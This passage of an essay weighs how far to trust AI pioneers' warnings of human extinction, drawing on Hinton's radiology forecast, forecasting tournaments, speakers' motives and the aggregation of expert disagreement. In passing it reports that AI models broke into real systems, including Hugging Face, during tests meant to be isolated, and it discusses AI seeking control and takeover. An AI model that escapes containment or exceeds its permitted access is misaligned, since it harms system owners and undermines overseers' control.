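Ballantyne recommends that experts who trespass on another field learn that field, answer a narrower question or work with people who know what they don't. They can also make a conditional claim and let others judge whether the condition holds. A founder could say that if companies build a superintelligence with present methods, nobody will be able to guarantee its goals, and let other specialists work out what happens next. Bengio comes closer to following this advice than Hinton. He has offered no figure this autumn, and he chairs the International AI Safety Report, which brings together about a hundred experts from many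 countries.

When Pauling made claims about vitamin C and cancer, he was venturing into a field where doctors were the recognised experts and had a way to test whether the treatment worked. No group has the same standing on whether AI could cause human extinction. The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. Safety researchers have worked on the danger for longest, but a sceptic can reply that they were worried before they started, and that getting to a question first doesn't entitle them to exclude others from it.

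If no field covers the whole question, then everyone who answers it confidently is going beyond their expertise, including the people who answer no. LeCun knows no more about epidemics than Hinton does. But the feared scenario is a chain of events, so LeCun could defend his position, in a way Hinton can't, by showing that one of those events won't happen. If he could prove that engineers will always be able to contain such systems, he wouldn't need to know about war or disease. He has sketched designs with built-in safety limits, but nobody has tested them on a system more capable than people, so for now his confidence goes beyond his evidence too.

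Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing, or making judgments outside one's own field, is justified more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided that the trespasser has a good sense of how and to whom he should defer. Hinton meets that condition fairly well, since he lowers his public estimate of the risk out of respect for less worried colleagues. But those colleagues are AI researchers, who share his blind spots.

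### What insiders can see

Marcus applied a similar test to Jacob Coxon in September. He accepted Coxon's account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but saw much less reason to think that they understand how the world works outside their technical field. He complained that they seem to know nothing about how wars work, although they are in effect predicting one between people and machines. Even if machines wanted to take over and were clever enough to try, he argued, someone would still have to explain how that would lead to human extinction, and he had never seen anyone in that camp explain it well.

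Marcus's demand is fair, and he needs no expertise in war to make it. But he also calls extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy, a claim that does require some expertise in war, and he is a cognitive scientist. Ballantyne thinks people are free to investigate questions beyond their competence, and objects only when they give confident answers.

Bengio points out that company scientists see a model's dangers months before the public does. That is a good reason to listen to Coxon and Hubinger about unreleased models. It is also a reason to listen a little less to Bengio and Hinton, since neither works at one of the companies with the strongest unreleased systems.

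But people who see the same behaviour can still disagree about what it means. Coxon told *Wired* that the Hugging Face break-in was one of the reasons he spoke out. For *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked computer-security specialists about such incidents. Artem Dinaburg of the firm Trail of Bits said they had generally been security incidents and that better security practice might be the more attainable place to start, though he declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne was less reassuring, saying that when 10,000 agents work together, they will eventually find a way in. According to 董, Aidan Gomez, who helped invent the transformer (the network design behind today's chatbots) and now runs the AI company Cohere, blamed weak containment and saw no inner drive towards autonomy in the systems.

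Anthropic took about two months to revise its interpretation of incidents involving its own models, even though few people can have had better access to the evidence. In July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that should not have had an internet connection. It called these operational failures more than alignment failures. After finding a fourth case in September, it put more emphasis on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

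### The radiologists

A track record would be the best evidence of competence, and Hinton's includes a famous failure. In November 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do the job better within five or perhaps ten years, according to 新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). The ten-year mark passed last month. Demand for radiologists has risen by 26%, according to Dans (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists*. Their average salary in the United States reached $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton admits he was wrong.

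Critics sometimes overstate the case. The headline of *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) contrasts Hinton's forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area. But Hinton was talking about the doctors who read the scans, not the technicians who operate the scanners.

He was also partly right about the software. Dans writes that nearly all radiologists now use AI every day. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) describes systems that spot abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. Hinton's mistake was mainly about hospitals. He assumed they would no longer need radiologists once a program could read scans well. But Wu points out that somebody has to know when the program is wrong, and that takes a person who could have read the scan without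 it.

The failure matters for the extinction warning because Hinton judged the technology better than he judged what people would do with it. An extinction forecast also depends on what people will do, such as whether they hand control of important systems to AI and notice trouble in time. His record gives little reason to trust him on those questions. He does not always exaggerate, though. He has also erred in the other direction, once thinking the danger he now warns about was 30 to 50 years away.

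LeCun made a comparable mistake. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a system trained only on text, even a hypothetical "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models could answer questions about such situations before the end of that year. So founders on both sides of the dispute have misjudged how fast their own invention would develop.

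### Experts as forecasters

Experts in other fields have also predicted poorly. Philip Tetlock, whose study of expert predictions Mizrahi uses against arguments from authority, spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They estimated the probability of events such as a government falling or a war spreading. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the things they had called impossible happened. They were hardly more accurate about their own specialities than about other people's.

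Tetlock also found that experts who explained everything with one big idea made worse forecasts than those who drew on many small ones. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun made their careers by sticking to one big idea while most of their field thought it was hopeless. The stubbornness that helped them so much as scientists may not help them as forecasters.

In later tournaments, Tetlock found a small group of people who predicted political and economic events unusually well, mostly over a year or two. He called them superforecasters. In 2022, he and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear war and other dangers, and asked both groups about humanity's survival.

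*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which relies on the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for its own estimates, describes how the tournament worked. People first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups before the organisers mixed them. Most participants spent dozens of hours on it. They could earn money for writing persuasive explanations and, because a bet on extinction can't be paid out, for predicting what the other participants would say. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would converge on good predictions.

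The experts and superforecasters did not converge. By the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). (Extinction here included a fall in the world's population below 5,000.) They were furthest apart on AI. The AI experts gave it a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave it 0.38%, about an eighth as much.

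Few participants changed their minds during four months of paid argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will be able to check the forecasts. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants had a simpler explanation. One recalled that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he had asked.

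The result doesn't measure the founders' judgment, because the experts were not founders. About half of the experts also dropped out, and 42% had been to an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Who was right about AI so far

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what then happened.

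| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better here, though 8.6% was still a poor forecast. Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

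Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a further 18 months of forecasts and found the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Only the heads of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those in September 2026. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the advance in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

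Todd chose the list he is scoring and has argued for years that powerful AI may come soon, so he isn't neutral. He does count his own misses, which include giving AI only a 7% chance of such a mathematical result by the end of 2027. Some people expected too much. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that actual progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised that to about 75%.

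Forecasts of AI's economic effects held up well. Todd and most others had expected AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, and so far it hasn't had much. As with radiology, the technology advanced much faster than the world around it changed.

### From progress to extinction

The tournament data don't support putting more trust in the worried experts' forecasts of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each person's accuracy on the short-term questions with their views on long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, with the best short-term forecasters about as worried as the worst. The people most and least worried about AI had made similar predictions about the next few years, so the events of those years could hardly show which of them was right about 2100.

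The superforecasters' error still counts against their low estimate, which was based partly on their expectation that AI would improve slowly. A survey after the tournament shows roughly how much that expectation mattered. Respondents estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming that by 2070 AI could cheaply do all human work or had transformed the economy to a similar degree.

| | AI extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2100, assuming such AI by 2070 |
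|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The first column differs from the tournament's main results because it covers only people who answered the later survey, including just 21 of the AI experts. The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed fast progress. The experts' estimate also rose, and went from about nine times the superforecasters' estimate to six times. Most of the disagreement, then, was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. The comparison is imperfect, because AI that does all human work is not necessarily a superintelligence, and some superforecasters may have assumed that progress would stop there. Arrival in 2030 would also leave people much less time to prepare than arrival in 2070.

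A superforecaster who has learned from the past four years should therefore probably move from 0.2% to about 1%, perhaps higher. To reach Hinton's 10–20%, they would have to change their mind about other things too. Several teams in the tournament argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard, since an AI would have to hunt down islanders and forest tribes who posed no threat to it. Others replied that an engineered disease might do much of the killing. Epidemiologists and military planners could probably judge that dispute better than any of the founders.

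## Whether the speakers' motives discredit the warning

A competent expert can still lie or talk himself into a false belief. Many people who dismiss the warnings focus on what the speakers stand to gain and say little about neural networks or epidemics.

### What the accusers say

The most common accusation is that the warnings are advertising. As the philosopher LaBossiere (2026) explains the pitch in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, an AI powerful enough to kill everybody can surely also replace much of the workforce, and its makers look like heroes for building it before somebody worse does. Critics said much the same when the Statement on AI Risk came out in 2023. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm", according to PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff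 thought the signatories were bluffing, like people who shout "hold me back!", though he allowed that most of them meant well.

Baker also accused them of distracting the public and regulators from present harms such as stolen data and exploited labour. LaBossiere compares this to getting away with robbery by threatening murder. Margaret Mitchell, who once helped lead Google's AI ethics team, made the same charge against Hinton. According to O'Brien (2023), in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, she complained in May 2023 that he was skipping over discrimination and hate speech to worry about something more distant. She was also upset that he hadn't spoken out at Google after the company forced out Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of language models.

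Others suspect regulatory capture, in which a company persuades the government to write rules that the company can meet but its competitors can't. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that big technology companies were "lying" about some of the risks for this purpose, according to VentureBeat. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says the same about Amodei (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*).

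The last accusation is vanity. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball says that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and by now seems to believe it. On this view, these men find AI terrifying because they made it. A kinder explanation is that the founders are atoning for their life's work. Hinton encouraged that reading when he said he regretted his work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it (Fortune 2023, citing the *New York Times*). But he told Lazarus the same month that he didn't really have regrets, and that working on AI had been a wise decision at the time.

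### Three replies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks the stories about advertising, distraction and capture are all plainly false. He gives three reasons in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

The first is that experts with no ties to the big AI companies worry as much as those who have them. He cites a survey of mostly academic researchers, along with Hinton and Bengio. The argument fits the founders well. Bengio never took a job with a technology giant, and Hinton no longer works for one. Hinton did have money in Cohere in 2023, but its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was complaining about fearmongering that same week, so warning of extinction would have been a strange way to promote the investment. Still, people outside the companies have interests too. A professor may enjoy the attention, and a safety researcher's grants may depend on the danger seeming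 large.

Alexander's second reason is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. In October 2013, before Amodei worked in technology, he took part in a long debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about it. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began. So neither man invented the fear to sell his chatbot, though either could have sincerely believed it and later found that it helped. However, a warning from someone who has worried since 2013 is weaker evidence than one from a late convert.

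His third reason is that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid. Some of what has happened supports him. The investor Gavin Baker complains that Amodei has helped turn the public against AI while local opposition is holding up data centres. Amodei replies that the real cause is a lack of trust. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that after Jacob Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A company trying to design its own regulation would not want such a bill. But the warnings didn't scare off investors. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, the largest such sale ever. Companies also do stupid things fairly often, so the stupidity of a plan is only modest evidence that nobody had it.

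The distraction charge doesn't fit Bengio, who talked about job losses, automated weapons and biased data for years before he talked about extinction. It fits Hinton better, but Mitchell's complaint is about Hinton's priorities, and he could have the wrong priorities and still be right about extinction. Separately, an experiment by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no sign that such warnings distract anyone.

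Testing the capture charge requires looking at the rules the companies ask for. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers and exempt smaller ones. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the company's leaked draft of a federal bill stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would also have overridden so much state law that he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. Anthropic seems to want regulation and to want to write it. Even proof of capture, however, would be little evidence about the danger. Untested drugs are dangerous even though expensive drug trials favour large drug companies over small ones.

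LeCun made a more careful version of this charge in 2023, according to Business Insider. He told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to restrict access to AI research. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun accepted that both men mean what they say.

Ball's accusation of vanity holds up best, because someone who overrates his own invention can be completely sincere. But vanity can't explain where the idea of AI doom came from, since Ball himself mentions Stephen Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as earlier prophets of it, and neither built any AI. Vanity might still explain why a founder finds a 10% chance of extinction more plausible than a 1% chance.

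### What sincerity is worth

A seller who offers a two-year warranty on a used car risks little if he knows the car is sound, but will probably lose a lot of money if he knows the gearbox is failing. The warranty is therefore better evidence of the car's condition than his saying that it "drives beautifully". Economists call such an offer a costly signal, meaning an act that would be expensive for someone who didn't believe what they were saying. Similarly, American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but when the original speaker can't testify, they may admit one that was so damaging to the speaker's own interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

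Both tests concern whether a warning is sincere, and how much evidence of sincerity adds depends on how much insincerity the listener already suspected. In the earlier illustration, a founder had a 70% chance of warning if the risk was serious and a 20% chance if it was not, so a warning raised the listener's belief that the risk was serious from 1% to 3.4%. Suppose some of those warnings are insincere, insincere warnings are equally likely whether or not the risk is serious, and the listener then learns for certain that this one is sincere.

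| Chance of an insincere warning | Chance of a sincere warning if the risk is serious | Chance of a sincere warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 4.3 | 4.2% |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 11 | 10% |

The cynic in the second row thinks most false alarms are publicity stunts, so she should take a warning much more seriously when somebody gives up a fortune to make it. The listener in the first row thinks false alarms are mostly honest mistakes, so the sacrifice gives her hardly any reason to change her estimate. An essayist in The Point describes reacting roughly as the cynic should, raising their estimate of the chance of disaster after hearing from someone they couldn't easily suspect of the usual biases.

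### What the speakers gave up

Hinton's departure from Google is the most famous of these signals but one of the weakest. When Ng spoke of lying in 2023, Hinton offered his departure as "a data point that does not fit this conspiracy theory", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He has since taken most of that back. In Storyboard18's *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton slams Big Tech for downplaying existential risks*, he calls the story of the honest scientist who had to leave "a myth". He was 75 and could no longer program well. In TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he says he had always planned to retire at that age. He had also told Lazarus that he wanted to say good things about Google, and that people would believe them more readily after he left.

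So Hinton probably gave up little by leaving. But he did correct a story that flattered him, which is slight evidence of his honesty. Alexander still tells that story, in which Hinton quit to raise the alarm full-time.

Bengio gave up more. He could have gone on collecting honours for his earlier work, but he moved his research to safety and had to admit that he'd been wrong for years. He might just have wanted a new problem to work on. He also now has an institution to support, LawZero, which started in 2025 with $30 million from donors including the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Both donors had worried about AI for years, so Bengio would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. But the money arrived two years after his first warnings,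 so it can't explain why he gave them.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although Alexander writes that refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested shares, and Kokotajlo has since become well known for his forecasts, but he couldn't have counted on either when he refused. He might have refused on principle while only mildly worried about AI, but it is harder to believe that he wasn't worried at all.

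Coxon likely gave up millions of dollars by leaving Anthropic when he did, according to Alexander. He denies that his posts were a marketing stunt for Anthropic, and the denial is easy to believe because they accused the company of gambling with people's lives. He did gain an enormous audience, which might tempt anyone, and his earlier pay may have made the loss easier to bear. His sacrifice is good evidence that he is frightened. It is also some evidence for his claim that his colleagues are frightened, because someone who gives up that much money to speak probably isn't inventing what he heard at work.

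Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed him up and kept their jobs. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is something like a statement against interest, since his employer was about to sell shares. But candour about danger is part of Anthropic's reputation, and he may have judged, correctly, that the company would not fire him for the remark.

A chief executive who issues warnings and keeps building gives up much less. Some of his warnings are even compulsory. As Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, a company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to disclose its risks in a prospectus, perhaps including existential ones. A careful lawyer would include such a warning whether or not anyone at the company believed it.

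Amodei's answers on television don't fit the theory that the warnings are advertising very well. Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res (2026), writes in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Amodei changed the subject, and that the closest he came to an answer was saying the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is a harsh critic who thinks the danger is far greater than Amodei does. But if Amodei thought that warning of extinction helped sell software, he would presumably have said yes.

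These cases are a biased sample, since reporters write about people who resign and hardly ever about equally well-informed people who stay because they aren't worried. The resignations show that some insiders sincerely believe the warning, but not how many do.

### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that it is natural to ask whether people who fear superintelligence and still build it at full speed belong to a "death cult". A less dramatic explanation is that they don't really believe what they say.

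Their usual answer is that somebody worse would build it. Marks gives this as one of the reasons, alongside commercial pressure. The reasoning can be coherent. Suppose a company's leaders think that superintelligence is coming whatever they do, with a 20% chance of killing everyone if a careless rival builds it first and 15% if they do. By their own estimate, they reduce the risk by five percentage points if they win. But the argument also depends on their really being more careful, and on their entry not speeding up their rivals. If their entry raises the risk to 25% when a rival wins and 20% when they do, the world would have been no worse off, and possibly better off, if they had stayed out.

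This answer therefore can't settle whether they are sincere. A worried executive would give it, and so would a greedy one.

People who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether companies that share the fear are justified in building it. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the companies that care most about safety to be in front, and to use their lead for safety research just before anyone else catches up. Buterin objects that this amounts to the same plan as openly trying to dominate the world's AI, since the people behind both plans think they are the good guys and must therefore hurry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to go on. LaBossiere compares the companies to a man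 who won't stop a project that might blow up the neighbourhood because another neighbour would do it anyway, and argues that the sensible response is to stop both of them.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a middle course in which a company stops training more capable models, moves its staff to safety work and products, and starts again if nobody follows. The company would give up far less than by quitting for good, so if it believed its own warnings, it ought to find this option tempting. OpenAI did pause some of its training for two weeks last summer, after its models hacked Hugging Face. In February, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own, according to the Center for AI Safety. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found his proposals "relatively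 toothless" and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety organised, brought these complaints together on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Anthropic had answered similar charges from Coxon in September by saying that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

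The signatories include Soares, Irving, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that Verdon's name appears next to that of Max Tegmark, who has campaigned against building AI that fast. People who think AI will probably kill everyone and people who think the idea is silly could both sign, because the statement is about Anthropic's conduct. It is a serious criticism of the company, but it gives no reason to think extinction is less likely.

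The charge of inconsistency does not apply to Hinton, who has stopped building AI. It applies only weakly to Bengio, because his organization, LawZero, is building AI that makes predictions but takes no actions of its own.

### The people who dismiss the danger

Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he runs an AI company has to discount LeCun's reassurances too. LeCun has worked for or run an AI company since 2013. His present company, which Alexander values at $3 billion, is betting that language models are a dead end, so when LeCun says present AI isn't clever enough to control anybody, he is also more or less promoting his business. His former employer, Meta, has created four political committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million on the effort in 2026, according to Platformer. However, LeCun left a very senior job at Meta to bet on his view of the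 technology, which suggests that he holds it sincerely, even if a successful start-up would also make him rich.

The people who dismiss the danger seem to have stronger financial motives than Hinton and Bengio do. Jensen Huang sells the chips that AI companies run on, and Gomez sells language models. Sacks and Gavin Baker invest in technology companies, and Ng runs a fund for AI start-ups. Government officials may have no shares at stake, but a Pentagon official who wants better weapons, or a White House adviser who wants to beat China, also has reasons to dismiss the danger.

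Some sceptics pass this test easily. Gary Marcus is critical of the AI companies and signed the November statement, though his reputation depends partly on AI being overrated, just as Bengio's now depends partly on AI being dangerous. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms often work for organisations that study those harms, which compete with safety groups for attention and donations. Almost everyone who knows enough about AI to have an informed opinion has some stake in it.

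### Motives and arguments

The chemist August Kekulé said he worked out the ring structure of benzene after dozing by the fire and seeing a snake seize its own tail. The dream was a very poor reason to believe in the ring, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained how benzene behaves. Rejecting it because of the dream would have been an example of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim only by where it came from.

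People who reject the extinction warning only because companies profit from it are making a mistake. Bengio argues that a very capable system would tend to seek control, whatever its goal. Whether that argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it or who profits from it, so a critic has to find a faulty step in the reasoning.

Motive matters when the listener is relying on the speaker's word. She can't check Coxon's account of what his colleagues say in private, or Hinton's feeling that about 10% is right, so she needs to know whether they would say these things whether or not they were true. If they would, their testimony is worth nothing, but bias alone can't make it evidence against the claim. A listener who raised her estimate because of a founder's warning, and then learned that he would have given it regardless, should return to her original estimate, not go below it. LaBossiere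 similarly argues that executives who don't believe their own warnings could still be right by accident.

Testimony can be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's bias. If LeCun, who runs a company and has mocked these warnings for a decade, said that AI now frightened him, that would be stronger evidence than many more interviews with Hinton.

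## What to conclude when founders and researchers disagree

A person who hears two experts contradict each other usually can't redo their work to see who is right. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she could use instead:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other's
2. the number of other experts who agree with each side
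3. what people qualified to judge expertise think of each expert, including degrees and prizes
4. each expert's interests and biases
5. each expert's track record

Most of these kinds of evidence do little to help a layperson choose between Hinton and Bengio on one side and LeCun on the other. All three won the Turing Award, but neither that nor Hinton's Nobel was given for skill at forecasting. LeCun's interests count slightly against him because he has a company to promote. Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence because she can often check them herself, as when she sees an eclipse that an astronomer predicted. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction that way, and both sides have made embarrassing forecasts on smaller questions, Hinton about radiologists and LeCun about what language models would never learn.

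Goldman thought that a layperson who can't follow the arguments could still learn something from watching experts debate, for example if one keeps answering objections and the other keeps dodging them. Bengio and LeCun, each with a partner, debated in Toronto in June 2023 whether AI research poses an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. That shift made LeCun's side the winner under the rules, but a change of a few percentage points in one audience is weak evidence about which side was right.

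The remaining consideration is how many experts are on each side. The three founders are split two to one, and the split among AI researchers in general depends a lot on who asks them and how.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so each should now consider the two answers about equally likely. This is called the equal-weight view. Adam Elga supports it by imagining someone who always sides with himself when he and a friend disagree. After enough disagreements, that person would conclude that he was the better judge, although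 he had learned only that they disagreed.

Thomas Kelly objects that giving both opinions equal weight ignores the evidence the two people started with. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different answers, the prices on the bill still support the one who added correctly. Similarly, if Hinton's argument is sound and LeCun has misjudged it, Kelly's view implies that Hinton shouldn't meet LeCun halfway just because LeCun is also very clever. Kelly accepts that disagreement is evidence, but he thinks it has to be weighed with the rest of the evidence.

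Kelly may well be right about the friends, but his point doesn't much help a listener at the next table who hears their two totals and can't see the bill. Unless she has some other reason to trust one friend over the other, she has to give their totals roughly equal weight.

Elga himself doubted that equal weight applies straightforwardly to messy disputes. He noted that people who disagree about abortion also disagree about so many related questions that they seldom regard each other as peers. Hinton and LeCun's disagreement is somewhat similar. They disagree about whether language models understand what they write and whether such models could lead to superintelligence, so each can sincerely say that the other has been wrong about the relevant questions for years.

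Hinton gives his colleagues' opinions a lot of weight, which is why he usually puts the risk at 10–20% even though his own impression is above 50%. He hasn't explained how he gets from one figure to the other. If he took a weighted average of 50% for himself and 5% for his colleagues, he would get 15% by giving his own view only about 22% of the weight.

Hinton's public estimate of 10–20% already takes into account the views of people like LeCun, so averaging it with LeCun's own estimate counts LeCun twice. A reader who wants to combine the founders' opinions herself should start from Hinton's private estimate, which leaves out that adjustment. The 10–20% is the figure to use if she wants Hinton's judgement after he has considered everyone else's. If every expert published only an adjusted estimate, the estimates would cluster and look like agreement, so surveys would do better to ask for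 both numbers.

### Two warnings or one

A listener can also mistakenly count one opinion twice because two people voice it. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, she began with a 1% belief that the risk was serious, and Hinton's warning, with a likelihood ratio of 3.5, raised it to 3.4%. Suppose Bengio then warns her too. If he reached his view independently and his warning has the same ratio, her odds rise from 3.5:99 to 12.25:99, or 11%. If he would have repeated whatever Hinton said, his warning has a ratio of 1 and she stays at 3.4%. Goldman makes the same point about a guru with slavish followers, whose agreement adds no evidence because they would have agreed with him even if he had been wrong.

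Real cases fall between full independence and pure copying. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Bengio simply follows Hinton, and otherwise he judges for himself. Once Hinton has warned, Bengio warns with probability 0.85 if the risk is serious (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) and 0.6 if it isn't (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The ratio falls to about 1.4, and the listener ends up with a 4.8% probability that the risk is serious. Bengio's warning raises her estimate by only about a fifth as much as it would if he were certain to judge for himself.

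Bengio has described months of reluctant rethinking, so he didn't just copy Hinton. But the two men belonged to the same small circle of researchers for decades, changed their minds within months of each other after seeing similar systems, and now make much the same argument about goals and control. If that argument is flawed, they have probably both made the same mistake. However, LeCun disagrees with them despite coming from the same circle and even working under Hinton in Toronto in the 1980s, so membership can't have dictated the conclusion.

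The calculation also has to include LeCun's denial. In the same illustration, a founder's failure to warn had a likelihood ratio of 0.375. If his denial counts for no more than that, the listener's probability falls from 11% to 4.4% if the two warnings were independent, and from 4.8% to 1.8% if they were half copied. But a flat denial should count for more than silence. If its ratio is 0.2, two half-copied warnings and one denial return her to her starting probability of 1%.

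Long lists of signatures need a similar discount. Treating ten warnings as independent, with a ratio of 3.5 each, would take her from 1% to 99.96%. That is absurd, because people who sign the same statement have usually read the same arguments and often each other's work. The number of sceptics needs the same discount, since many of them are repeating points that LeCun made first.

### Turning three estimates into one

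A listener who wants to combine the experts' probabilities, when they give them, could use 15% for Hinton, the middle of his public range, and 20% for Bengio, roughly the figure he gave for a catastrophe in a 2023 interview. LeCun's figure is less clear, because lists of such estimates usually put him below 0.01%, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* cites a 2023 post of his for a figure of less than 1%.

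With 0.01% for LeCun, the ordinary average is 11.7% and the median, or middle estimate, is 15%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the three odds, which are 0.176, 0.25 and 0.0001. The cube root of their product is 0.0164, which is a probability of 1.6%.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15%, 20%, 0.01% | 11.7% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 15%, 20%, 1% | 12% | 15% | 7.1% |
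| 50%, 20%, 0.01% | 23.3% | 20% | 2.8% |

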